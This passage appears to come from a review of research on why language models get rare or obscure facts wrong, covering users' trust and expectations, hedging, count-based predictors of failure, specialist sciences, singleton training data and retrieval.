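The researchers also tested whether eight models succeeded where people would expect them to. They scored each expectation as follows:

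score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and b is the probability a person assigns to a correct answer. The weight α sets how much the model's errors count. A given α represents a user who relies on the model only when at least α/(1 + α) sure that its answer will be correct, which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The table gives the average scores for five of the models, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

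| Model | User needs to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models when errors and successes counted equally, and lowest when the user needed to be 99% sure. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence.

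The reversal is small, though. At α = 99 the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, so a score of 0.379 means that people would have given GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance on the questions it failed, and the figure for Alpaca is only a point or two lower. These scores also rest on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on BERT's predictions of what people would expect. More importantly, people expected every model to do fairly well on questions it then got wrong. Llama 2, for example, could work out where a player ended up after teammates swapped positions in a football match, but failed an almost identical question.

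These models are now old, and people's ideas about what models can do have probably changed. Vafa and colleagues expected this and recommended collecting new judgements over time. The underlying problem remains. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites later work in which models did well on one test of a concept but poorly on another that a person who understood the concept would find easy. For example, a model might define metaphor correctly but fail to identify metaphors in a text.

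### Questions that people find hard

Users may also assume that a model will do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, tested 30 open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 8,640 French quiz questions written by people for human players. The questions cover 288 topics, with 30 questions per topic, each at beginner, confirmed or expert level. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25% right. On average, the models answered 60% of beginner questions correctly, 52% of confirmed ones and 48% of expert ones, so the human difficulty levels partly predict model accuracy over the whole set.

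The researchers then picked the models' six best and six worst topics and gave questions on them to five French speakers. The models outscored the people on the models' best topics, which included cities of the world and Alan Turing. The people did better on the models' worst topics, which included French cheeses, the tennis player John McEnroe and the comedian Jean-Marie Bigard. People's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models' scores on their worst topics stayed close to 25% at every level.

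How hard a question is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model, because people and models learn from different sources. A quiz writer calls a question easy if many people have come across the answer in shops, at school or on television, but a model needs text that states it. One beginner question asks which industrial cheese has a coating of red paraffin, and anyone who has bought a Babybel knows the answer. All 30 models gave the correct diameter of the golden sphere at Auroville in India, but only four correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a merchant.

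A subject's fame is not a much better guide, because a well-known topic can still contain many facts that few documents state. McEnroe, for example, is famous. Mosolova and Seddah searched for the topics' keywords in the training data of an OLMo 3 model and found fewer than 100,000 occurrences for only 21% of the topics. A model's general strength in a field is not a safe guide either. All 30 models missed the same 362 questions, and programming had the highest share of these (7.2%).

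The comparison with people has several weaknesses:

- The flat scores partly follow from how the researchers chose the topics. A topic has to average close to 25% to be among the six worst of 288, and scores seldom fall far below chance, so the models had little room to decline. What the selection can't explain is why such topics exist at all, with beginner questions that people can answer and 30 models mostly can't.
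- The five participants were the researchers' colleagues, with an average age of about 30. Mosolova and Seddah call the comparison a pilot.
- None of the models had more than 70 billion parameters, and larger ones may know more about cheese.

A model's accuracy can also depend on the language of the question. On 52% of 3,300 questions asked in six languages, the average model was right in some languages and wrong in others. Some of this inconsistency is luck, since random guessing would produce it on 82% of the questions. But a user who asks only in French can't tell that the same model would have answered correctly in English.

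### How an answer reads

Once the model has replied, the user can look for clues in its wording. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested how informative that wording is, and registered their hypotheses before scoring any answers. They asked five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions, of which 78 were general and 64 were specialist ("niche"). Each question had a complete version and a vague one that left out the person or thing it was about. For example, the vague version of a question about which tribe Geronimo led was "Of which tribe was this chief?" They used separate questions to test whether models respond differently to lay and expert askers.

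| Hypothesis | Result | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Models get vague specialist questions wrong at least 15 points more often than clear general ones | 67.2% wrong against 28.9% | Yes |
| Models still sound sure when they are wrong | 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, such as "I think" or "might" | Yes |
| Every model gets specialist questions wrong at least 10 points more often than general ones | 57.4% wrong against 34.0%, with a gap of 21.0 to 25.1 points in each model | Yes |
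| Behaviour depends on who is asking: stereotyped pronouns, different answers for lay and expert askers, fewer safety warnings for experts | Pronouns followed stereotypes, but experts got answers of similar length and no fewer warnings | In part |

The first comparison changes both the subject and the clarity of the question, and clarity alone affects accuracy. When the researchers removed the subject from a question, the share of attempted answers that were wrong rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. The models asked for clarification 33.7% of the time and otherwise nearly always answered. Only 27 of 471 answers mentioned the missing context or named the person or thing the model had assumed. This may matter for obscure people and places with famous namesakes, because a model can answer about the namesake without the user noticing.

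The gap between specialist and general questions is weak evidence about rarity, because the two groups came from different tests. More than half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, which was designed to elicit common misconceptions rather than to ask about rare facts. Models also got more of the geography questions wrong (64.4%) than the clinical ones (58.3%), although geography counted as general. This is partly because 14 of the 142 questions referred to answer options that the models never saw. Without those questions, the models got 54.5% of the specialist questions and 28.6% of the general ones wrong.

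A reader could learn little about whether an answer was right from whether it was hedged. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers were wrong 40.2% of the time. Hedging was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56. The researchers had also planned to ask each question repeatedly and check whether the answers agreed, but did not do so.

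To test the last hypothesis, they asked 50 medical questions anonymously and then again as a patient, a physician and a researcher. Answers averaged 188 words for the anonymous user, 259 for the patient, and 268 each for the physician and the researcher. They measured length but not quality, so the results don't show whether claiming expertise gets a more accurate answer.

#### Longer explanations and trust

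Longer answers can make people trust a model more without good reason. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated this probability. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own token probabilities.

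The overestimate depends partly on the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions that spread the models' confidence evenly from low to high, so the models got only 50 to 63% right. People used to a model that is usually right would overestimate the models' accuracy on such a set. The poor AUROC is firmer evidence, because misjudging overall accuracy doesn't affect it.

In a second experiment, people trusted long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) more than short ones (24 to 34 words), but were no better at judging them. They gave lower estimates of the chance that an answer was right when its explanation began with "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the stated certainty matched the model's token probability, people's estimates became better calibrated and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording could therefore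 help readers if models expressed doubt at the right times, but Sadi and colleagues' results suggest that by default they mostly don't.

Participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a subject did not judge the answers significantly better. This is weak evidence about specialists, because the participants were members of the public who mostly lacked expertise in the subjects. On questions where they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Actual familiarity with a subject may help more. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT. Most could assess its accuracy when they knew the subject, and others checked elsewhere.

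### Whether public counts do better

A user can look up a count before asking instead of relying on how a question feels. Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, tested how well counts predict a model's errors. An ontology is a standard vocabulary in which every term has a code. In the Human Phenotype Ontology, which covers patients' symptoms and other abnormalities, the code for ataxia (poor coordination) is HP:0001251. The researchers asked GPT-4o and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for the codes of all 18,988 terms in this ontology and 4,023 Gene Ontology terms for parts of the cell.

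The models got 8.8% and 9.3% of the phenotype codes right, and 17.8% and 16.7% of the cell codes. To predict which terms they would get right, the researchers used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. They gave it nine features, including:

- how many times curators had attached the term to a disease or protein (its annotations), and whether they had done so at all
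- how often the name and the code each appear in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers
- the length of the name and the term's depth in the ontology's hierarchy

The table shows how well it predicted the phenotype codes.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the predictions | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Precision: share of predicted successes that were real | 0.75 | 0.82 |
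| Recall: share of real successes that it predicted | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| F1 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The regression's accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Llama gets the codes right for only about 93 of every 1,000 phenotype terms, so a program that always predicted failure would be right about 91% of the time. The regression predicts success for about 48 of those 1,000 terms and is correct for about 36, so it misses more than half of Llama's successes. Its AUROC is more impressive, because always predicting failure would score only 0.5.

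A term's annotation count and the number of times its code appears in papers were among the strongest predictors of whether it got the right code. Curators had never used 40.4% of the phenotype terms, and only 0.3% of those got the right code. That implies a success rate of about 15% for the terms they had used. For cell terms, the success rates were 0.4% for unused terms and somewhat under 40% for used ones. An annotation count of zero therefore predicted failure almost perfectly, but a higher count only made success more likely.

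How often a term's name appears can mislead a user about whether a model knows the term's code. In the two ontologies, the models knew the codes for cell terms about twice as well as those for phenotype terms, although phenotype names appear in an average of about 30,900 papers and cell names in about 4,000. The codes themselves appear far less often than the names, about 10 times on average for a cell term and once for a phenotype term. Length and depth, which a person might take as signs of an obscure term, predicted little.

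Models did better on phenotype codes that begin with three zeros, though the reason isn't obvious. Hier and colleagues suggest that this comes from how the models split numbers into tokens. Another possibility is that low numbers belong to older, more widely used terms.

#### When similar counts hide large differences

Counts work less well for people. Li compared the citations of 345 computer scientists with the share of 140 models that recognised them.

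| Citations | Researchers | Average share of models that recognised them | Researchers whom most models recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 36 | 7% | 0% |
| 100–499 | 78 | 16% | 10% |
| 1,000–4,999 | 111 | 38% | 37% |
| 10,000 or more | 32 | 59% | 69% |

Citations and h-index, a related measure of a researcher's output, together explained only about 35% of the variation. As with the codes, low counts were more informative than high ones. At most 15% of the models recognised any given researcher with fewer than 50 citations, but many researchers with more than 10,000 were also little known.

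On average, 16% of models recognised a researcher with 100 to 499 citations, but 69% recognised one with 318 citations, whose work is connected to the file-sharing system IPFS. Li found that at least 86% of models recognised researchers with a very popular software tool or their own Wikipedia page, whatever their citation count. Specialists in programming languages averaged fewer citations than specialists in computer architecture, but a larger share of models recognised them (44% against 18%). Li attributes these differences to tutorials, blog posts and course materials, which repeat some researchers' names far more than the papers do.

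The citation count can also be wrong. Li looked closely at a few highly cited researchers whom models rarely recognised and found that OpenAlex had credited most of them with the papers of a namesake in chemistry, medicine or another field.

Other evidence on scholars is also mixed. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) cites a test of 17 models on 549 computer science papers, in which the models' recall of a paper correlated only weakly with its later citations (rank correlation 0.15). *Remembering Unequally* (2025) found that three models listed the co-authors of highly cited researchers more accurately than those of less cited researchers, except in clinical medicine.

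For facts about places and institutions, page views did better. On 78 of Li's questions, page views had a correlation of 0.77 with the share of models that knew the answer. The number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the subject had a correlation of 0.50 across all 557 such questions, and added nothing once Li took page views into account.

The kind of fact also matters. After accounting for the number of language editions, Li found that the founding years of journals were about 20 points easier than expected, and those of towns and other places about 31 points harder. Reference lists often repeat information about journals, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its own page.

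### What a specialist can predict before asking

Specialists often know how many papers report a finding, which gives them an advantage over other users. A zoologist who wants to know where collectors first found a particular beetle can usually say whether the answer is in one paper from the 1930s or in every field guide. Vafa and colleagues and Steyvers and colleagues both recruited members of the public online, so neither study shows how well specialists use such knowledge to predict a model's answers.

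A specialist can predict with some confidence that a model will fail when almost no text states the exact fact. For a question that links a beetle to a place, the relevant documents are those that give both, rather than all those that mention the beetle. The model is also less likely to infer the answer if it is an arbitrary code, date or number. When a search finds only one or two documents that state the fact, it makes sense to consult them directly.

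Success is harder to predict than failure. A correct answer is more likely when many documents cover a fact, but a small model can still do badly where a large one does well, as Smith and colleagues found for scholarly references. A specialist can roughly estimate a particular model's accuracy by asking it a few dozen questions with known answers, of the same kind and about the same rarity as the questions of interest. Correct answers about famous beetles, or about a different kind of fact, would not show that the model is reliable on obscure beetles.

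Even a user who knew that figure could not tell from it which answers are wrong. If a model gets 80% of such questions right, its list of 50 beetles and the places where collectors first found them will contain about ten errors, and most of those will probably read like the correct entries.

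## Evidence from specialist sciences

Most of the tests described so far use general knowledge, but two covered scientific knowledge. Models listed fewer real references on topics with few publications, and they almost never gave the correct codes for ontology terms that curators had not used. Researchers have since looked for the same decline in genetics, medicine, linguistics and materials science, each of which has its own way of measuring rarity.

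Questions about rare items may also be harder, so the cleanest test is to ask the same question about well-known and obscure things of the same kind, with nothing else changed. Few of the studies in this section do this. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones probably score higher, so the comparisons within each study are more useful than the absolute scores.

### Genes

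In *SciHorizon-Gene*, Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) used gene labels in databases to separate well-studied genes from neglected ones. When researchers have predicted a gene but it has no standard symbol yet, the database lists it under a provisional one, LOC followed by a number. These genes typically have few papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, while named genes have more. The team generated over 540,000 questions about more than 190,000 human genes and tested 27 models on a sample of 2,710. On all three multiple-choice tasks where they compared the two groups, the models were substantially more accurate on named genes.

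Part of that gap comes from clues in the gene names, regardless of how much a model has read. The symbol INSR abbreviates "insulin receptor", and MIR21 starts with the usual prefix for a gene that makes a microRNA. A model can often work out the full name or type of such a gene from its symbol alone. An LOC number contains no such clues. Huang and colleagues suggest both exposure and clues as explanations, but their comparison can't show how much each contributes.

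For some of their questions, the database lists no synonym or chromosome for the gene, and the correct choice is "no right answer". Larger and newer models chose it more often than smaller and older ones, and most models did so more reliably for synonyms than for chromosomes. GPT-4o did best. As in the Arctic science test, though, a model may do well on these questions simply because it readily declines to answer.

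Other questions have several correct answers, such as which proteins are related to a gene. Models usually chose correct items but missed others. Their overall score (F1) correlated more strongly with recall, the share of correct items they found (0.96 to 0.97), than with precision, the share of their chosen items that were correct (0.69 to 0.86). A model asked for every protein related to a gene is therefore likely to leave some out. The study doesn't show whether the missing items are the less documented ones.

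Huang and colleagues also gave the models PubMed abstracts about the gene, which brought no consistent gain. When asked to list a gene's functions in the standard terms of the Gene Ontology, the models had about the same precision but lower recall, and they produced more terms that don't exist in the ontology. When asked to summarise a gene's function, they wrote longer summaries that were slightly less similar to the database's own.

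That last result is partly due to the scoring. For the gene SHOC2, GPT-4o wrote a summary nearly three times as long when it had the abstracts, and added accurate details from them about how the protein works with an enzyme. The database's short summary doesn't mention that enzyme, so the score for overlapping wording fell from 0.225 to 0.185, though a biologist might well have preferred the longer version.

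### Medical facts and rare diseases

Jiaxi Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fact or Guesswork*, tested language models on single medical facts, so that a wrong answer would point to missing knowledge rather than failed reasoning. They took facts from the Unified Medical Language System, a database that links millions of medical concepts, and turned them into 3,000 statements for the models to judge true or false, such as that a certain drug is unsafe for patients with a certain condition. For each true statement, they made three false ones by replacing one item with another of the same type.

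Accuracy was 0.95 for proteins and 0.93 for drugs in clinical use, but 0.55 for hormones and 0.41 for signs and symptoms. Some of the statements that models got wrong contained rare terms, such as "swallow syncope" (fainting on swallowing) and the little-used steroid fluprednisolone. Li and colleagues then looked up how often the terms appear in PubMed. Among the five types of concept with the highest accuracy and the five with the lowest, those with low accuracy tended to have terms that appear less often on average.

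This is weak evidence for an effect of rarity. It compares ten averages, chosen because they were extreme, and the types differ in the relationships they involve as well as in frequency. The scores are also hard to interpret because three statements in four are false. A program that always answered "false" would score 0.75, higher than the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Ministral (0.71 each).

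If the statements about symptoms had the same mix, a score of 0.41 would mean that models accepted at least 45% of the false ones. One possible reason is that some of the statements labelled false are true. Many diseases share symptoms, and Li and colleagues checked their swapped statements only against the facts they had extracted themselves.

In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, diagnosing rare diseases from real hospital records. They sampled 1,000 patients from a research database, and software found mentions of rare diseases in the notes of 223. Four medical students checked the mentions, and for 145 patients at least three students agreed that the disease was genuine. Each model received a list of the patient's symptoms and other findings and gave ten rare diseases as the most likely diagnoses. The table gives the percentage of 192 diagnoses that each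 model found.

| Model | Ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 20.3 | 35.9 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 18.2 | 30.2 | 37.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, 24 billion | 13.0 | 27.6 | 33.3 |
| OpenBioLLM, 70 billion | 9.5 | 17.9 | 26.3 |
| Mixtral | 6.8 | 15.8 | 22.6 |

Badhe and colleagues cite this study in their survey as evidence that models handle common conditions well and rare ones badly. The study includes no common diseases, so it can't support the first half of that claim. We don't know how often the same models would have found pneumonia or diabetes in similar records.

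The records themselves are also difficult. They list an average of about 128 findings per patient, which can be more than ten times as many as in earlier public test sets, and many of the findings are presumably unrelated to the rare disease. The top-ten scores were about 35% lower than in an earlier study that identified rare-disease patients by their diagnostic codes. Models did better when a patient's findings closely matched the documented profile of the disease, so unusual cases account for some of the failures.

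*One Score, Two Decisions* did compare rarer and less rare diseases and found a very large gap. Like *MIMIC-RD*, though, it measures rarity by the number of patients, and medical writers may discuss a disease at length even if it affects very few people.

### The grammar of little-known languages

Linguistics allows a comparison closer to the ideal, because linguists ask the same questions about every language. The World Atlas of Language Structures records up to 192 features, such as word order or the number of consonants, for 2,660 languages. Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, turned the atlas's entries into multiple-choice questions. One question is how large a language's consonant inventory is, with five options from "small" to "large".

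Averaged over all features, GPT-4o answered 36.7% of questions correctly, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) 26.5%, and Gemma 3 (27 billion) 24.6%. Random guessing would get 23.4%, and always choosing the most common value of each feature would get 53.9%, more than any of the models. The averages are low partly because the atlas mostly covers languages with almost no digital text.

Arčon and colleagues grouped the languages into six classes by how much digital material exists for them. Across the whole atlas, the rank correlation between class and GPT-4o's accuracy was only 0.227, but many languages have just a few recorded features, so their scores are largely noise. In the atlas compilers' sample of 100 varied languages, each with 95 to 159 recorded features, the correlation was 0.734 for GPT-4o, 0.710 for Llama and 0.598 for Gemma. GPT-4o answered about 70% of the questions about Hebrew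 and English correctly, but 28% for Imonda, a language of Papua New Guinea, and 25% for Maricopa, an indigenous language of Arizona.

Difficulty doesn't easily explain a gap of that size, since the questions about Maricopa and English are largely the same. A model may also answer as if every question were about English, which would help it on languages that resemble English, as several of the best-documented languages do. The researchers trained a classifier to predict from eight properties of a language whether accuracy on it would be high, middling or low. The number of Wikipedia articles in the language mattered most for all three models. The digital-resource class came second and similarity to English third, so this habit could account for part of the gap, though probably not most of it.

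The team also compared branches of grammar. Models did best on vocabulary and verbs, and sounds were among their worst branches. GPT-4o's accuracy on a branch correlated at 0.715 with the logarithm of the average number of Google results for that branch's features. The correlation was 0.571 for Gemma and 0.045 for Llama.

The figure of 0.715 comes from only nine branches, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.1 to 0.94. The absence of any link for Llama is another reason for caution. The search counts also measure how much people write about a feature in general, and there may be thousands of pages about tone but none that describe the tones of a particular language. The comparison between languages is therefore better evidence that rarity matters.

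### Materials and the variety of contexts

Researchers can count how often a fact appeared in a model's training data if they supply that data themselves. Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, did this with MatKG, a collection of 5.4 million facts that software extracted from the materials science literature. They turned facts into questions, such as what the key properties of barium titanate are, and tested models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task.

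Before fine-tuning, the models gave the expected answer first for only 2 to 6% of questions. Afterwards, the best model, GPT-4.1-mini, reached 68%, and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters reached 62%. The team split the test questions into five groups by how often the correct answer appeared as an answer in the fine-tuning data. Accuracy after fine-tuning rose steadily from the rarest group to the most frequent. How often the subject of the question appeared made no visible difference.

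Venugopal and colleagues explain this by the variety of contexts in which a material appears during training. PZT, a ceramic common in sensors, is the answer to hundreds of training questions about sensors, crystal structures and electrical behaviour. When a new question asks for materials that produce a voltage under pressure, the model can connect it to PZT through these related topics, even if no training question linked PZT to that property. A material that appears in only a few questions has fewer such links.

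The explanation is plausible and fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that varied biographies make facts easier to recall. But the experiment doesn't separate variety from repetition, because answers that appear in more questions also appear in a wider variety of them. It also doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the model learned to prefer frequent answers. Such a model would be right more often when the correct answer is frequent, even if it had learned nothing about the material in question.

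Before fine-tuning, accuracy was about 4 to 5% in all five groups, and the researchers conclude that the frequency effect came from fine-tuning, not pretraining. But scores that low can't show much of a trend. MatKG accepts only certain phrases as answers, so a model could know a good deal about barium titanate without giving one of them.

The models failed differently on numerical questions. They made ten predictions of each compound's band gap, a property that affects how well the compound conducts electricity. Before fine-tuning, the ten answers mostly agreed but were far from the true value, while answers about crystal types and MatKG facts varied from run to run. This suggests that asking a model the same question twice is a poor way to catch numerical errors.

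### Models trained on a field's own texts

Training a model further on the literature of its field, a natural remedy, has had mixed results. Huang and colleagues tested several biomedical models. In their overall ranking, Google's MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters, scored 41.3, while the general model Gemma 3 of the same size scored 47.8. The two averages cover different tasks, because Gemma 3 has no score for the Gene Ontology task, on which MedGemma, like most models, did badly. The table therefore compares three pairs of models on the other seven tasks.

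| Biomedical model | Score | General model of the same size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, 27 billion parameters | 44.9 | Gemma 3 | 47.7 |
| Bio-Medical Llama 3, 8 billion | 36.8 | Llama 3.1 | 44.6 |
| BioMistral, 7 billion | 37.0 | Mistral | 38.5 |

No biomedical model outperformed the general model it was paired with, but the gap was large in only one pair. In the study by Eiz AlDin and colleagues, OpenBioLLM, a biomedical version of Llama 3, found 26.3% of the rare diseases in its top ten, while the general Llama 3.3 found 40.1%. Llama 3.3 was released after the model OpenBioLLM builds on, so general improvements may explain some of the difference.

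Li and colleagues found the opposite on their medical statements, where the medical models Meditron (7 billion parameters) and MeLLaMA (13 billion) scored 0.82 and 0.83. These scores were close to the average of the GPT models they tested and well above the 0.71 of general open models with 8 billion parameters. MeLLaMA's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely than the general open models' confidence matched theirs.

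The content of the extra training text could explain the disagreement. Medical papers and guidelines often state which drugs suit which conditions, the kind of fact Li and colleagues asked about. Huang and colleagues suggest that biomedical papers and clinical notes seldom state a gene's basic attributes, which are mostly recorded in databases. If so, further training on a field's literature would help only with facts that the literature repeats.

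The materials results fit this account. Fine-tuning on facts from MatKG made models much better at MatKG questions, but training on one kind of task seldom helped with a very different kind. Models fine-tuned to predict band gaps classified compounds by crystal type with 13 to 35% accuracy, compared with 13 to 39% for models without fine-tuning.

### What an exam score leaves out

Developers often report their models' scores on professional exams, and these can be excellent. Badhe and colleagues write that in law, models may do very well on bar exam questions and still invent local statutes, the procedural rules of lower courts and rarely cited cases.

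Professional exams cover what every practitioner should know, which is also what textbooks, lecture notes and practice questions repeat most. The questions usually supply the facts of a case and ask the candidate to apply a well-known rule. A model can therefore pass by reasoning from common knowledge, without knowing details such as the contents of a particular county's ordinance.

Exams also sample a field unevenly. In the pool of questions that Huang and colleagues used to compare genes, 68% concern provisional LOC genes. A hypothetical model that correctly answered 80% of questions about named genes and 40% of those about LOC genes would score about 53% on the whole pool, but 80% on an exam that covered only named genes. Neither score suits every user, because most biologists usually ask about named genes, while someone investigating an unfamiliar stretch of DNA may ask almost entirely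 about LOC genes.

A model's score may change over time. Venugopal and colleagues gave OpenAI's models the same band-gap questions repeatedly over 18 months. GPT-4o's typical error varied by as much as 43% from its average, which they attribute to OpenAI changing the version behind the name in November 2024. A laboratory that tests a commercial model on the obscure materials it studies would need to repeat the test after each such change.

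### Why singletons can help discovery

One recent result suggests that rare facts in the training data can also help models. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that models made more correct predictions about things they had never seen when more of their training examples were singletons.

#### The argument

Their theory starts from Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on hallucination, which assumes that the corpus contains no evidence about which unseen statements are true. That assumption suits facts like birthdays, but in science known cases often make some unseen possibilities more plausible than others. A chemist, for example, may guess that a compound exists because similar ones do.

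Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore divide the unseen statements into two groups, a frontier of plausible candidates and a much larger mass of arbitrary ones. Each candidate on the frontier has a probability between α and β of being true. If D is the expected share of a model's output that consists of discoveries, meaning true statements absent from its training data, then approximately

α × (1 − ρ) × (M − c) ≤ D ≤ β × (M + c)

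Here M is the share of singletons in the training data, c is the model's calibration error, and ρ is the share of its unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. The full version has more terms, which become small when the training set is large and arbitrary falsehoods vastly outnumber truths.

Suppose candidates have between a 10% and a 30% chance of being true, ρ is 0.2 and c is 0.1. With 20% singletons, discoveries make up between 0.8% and 9% of the output. With 80% singletons, these limits rise to 5.6% and 27%, but each proposal is no more likely to be true. In both cases, an average of one to three in every ten proposals will be true, and the rest will be errors.

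#### The experiments

The researchers fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, on training sets of equal size in which the share of singletons ranged from 0 to 100%. In the materials task, a singleton was an example whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once in the training set. The model received a set of elements, target properties and a crystal structure with the elements' positions hidden, and had to give the exact formula. The test used formulas that first appeared in a public database between November 2024 and September 2025. In a second task, models had to find the single change to a stretch of DNA that would produce a given change in its activity in three cell types.

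The success rate rose with the share of singletons in both tasks and for both models. With 16 attempts at each material, gpt-oss-20b found the right formula for 21.3% of materials when training included no singletons, 22.5% when half were singletons and 27.8% when all were, so most of the gain came in the upper half of the range. The effect also held when every training set contained the same number of element combinations, so a wider range of combinations can't fully explain it.

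The models also invented more formulas when the test materials came from the same version of the database as the training data. On the later materials, almost all of their proposals were absent from the training data anyway, and a higher share of singletons led them to replace some wrong proposals with correct ones.

When the model made three or five passes through the training set instead of one, its success rate no longer rose with the share of singletons, and its calibration error grew as that share increased. Singletons from the DNA task also tended to help with materials when the model trained on both kinds of data, but a model trained only on DNA did poorly on materials regardless of the share of singletons.

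#### How both results can hold

The studies of recall test whether a model can reproduce a fact it saw once. Uzunoglu and colleagues test whether it can predict something it has never seen. A model may learn from an example without being able to repeat it. For instance, a model shown one compound from each of 10,000 element combinations can learn something general about how elements combine, even if it later can't recall most of those compounds. The tasks that researchers planted in OLMo's training data worked similarly.

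"Singleton" also means something different in the two settings. In the materials task, a singleton is an element combination with only one example, so a training set without singletons may still contain compounds that each appear once. The experiment therefore varied how many training examples shared an element combination, rather than how often the model read a given fact. It also tested models soon after brief fine-tuning, before later training could erase what they had learned.

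The benefit depends on a learnable pattern. Chemistry limits which formulas are possible, so known compounds provide evidence about unknown ones. The sciences also contain many arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, such as gene identifiers, the place where a species was first collected and the author of an obscure paper.

The gain is also modest. Even in the best case, gpt-oss-20b failed to find the right formula within 16 attempts for about 72% of the materials, and a chemist would have to test its proposals to learn which were correct. Uzunoglu and colleagues counted only exact matches with the database, so some of the proposals counted as wrong may be valid materials that nobody has recorded.

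## What looking facts up repairs, and what it leaves

A model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a gene's identifier, from related examples. If its weights hold the fact, thinking sometimes brings it back, as *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found. Otherwise the fact has to come from a document. When an assistant with web access answers a question by looking it up, it goes through four steps:

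1. The model decides whether to search or to answer from its weights.
2. It turns the question into one or more short queries.
3. A search engine compares each query with the documents in its index and returns a few of them.
4. The model reads the results and writes an answer.

Rarity can cause a failure at each step of looking up a fact. The model may not detect that it lacks the fact, and so never search. The search engine may return a page about a better-known namesake. The model may misread the right page, or give a more familiar answer instead. Sometimes no search can succeed, because nobody has written the fact down or the only paper that contains it is behind a paywall.

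### What the early experiments found

When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the right Wikipedia paragraph with each question, accuracy rose most on questions about rare facts, and the models' weakness there disappeared. They then replaced that paragraph with the three best paragraphs found by BM25, a long-established keyword search method. BM25 scores a passage by how many of the query's words it contains. Uncommon words count for more, and long passages get no advantage from their length. In a collection of a million passages, a word that occurs in ten of them has a weight of about 11.5, and a word that occurs in half of them about 0.7, so an unusual surname nearly decides the ranking by itself. With BM25's paragraphs, the models were more accurate than without help at every level of frequency, and they gained the most on rare facts. But BM25 found the answer somewhat less often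 when the fact was rare.

A failed search can also do damage. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 the top Wikipedia paragraph from Contriever, a search engine that learns to match questions with passages, for each question in PopQA. The paragraph contained the answer 42% of the time. Their published figures imply the following accuracies:

| | Paragraph contains the answer | Paragraph does not |
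|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 alone | 51% | 22% |
| GPT-3 with the paragraph | 84% | 10% |

Giving GPT-3 a paragraph found by search raised its overall accuracy by only 7 points, because a useless paragraph roughly halved its accuracy on the questions where one appeared. On one question in ten, GPT-3 was right without the paragraph and wrong with it. Even with a good paragraph, it got about one question in six wrong.

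### Searching only below a popularity threshold

The damage fell mainly on popular subjects, which GPT-3 already knew about. Mallen and colleagues therefore built a system that searches only when the subject's Wikipedia page views are below a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each type of question, such as who directed a film:

1. Take a set of questions of that type with known answers.
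2. Record whether the model answers each one correctly with search and without it.
3. For every possible cutoff in page views, count the correct answers the system would give if it searched below the cutoff and relied on the model's weights above it.
4. Keep the cutoff with the highest count.

Suppose 60 of 100 films have fewer than 1,000 views a month. The model gets 10 of these right alone and 28 with search. For the 40 better-known films, it gets 30 right alone and 24 with search. Never searching gives 40 correct answers, always searching gives 52, and searching only for films with fewer than 1,000 views gives 58.

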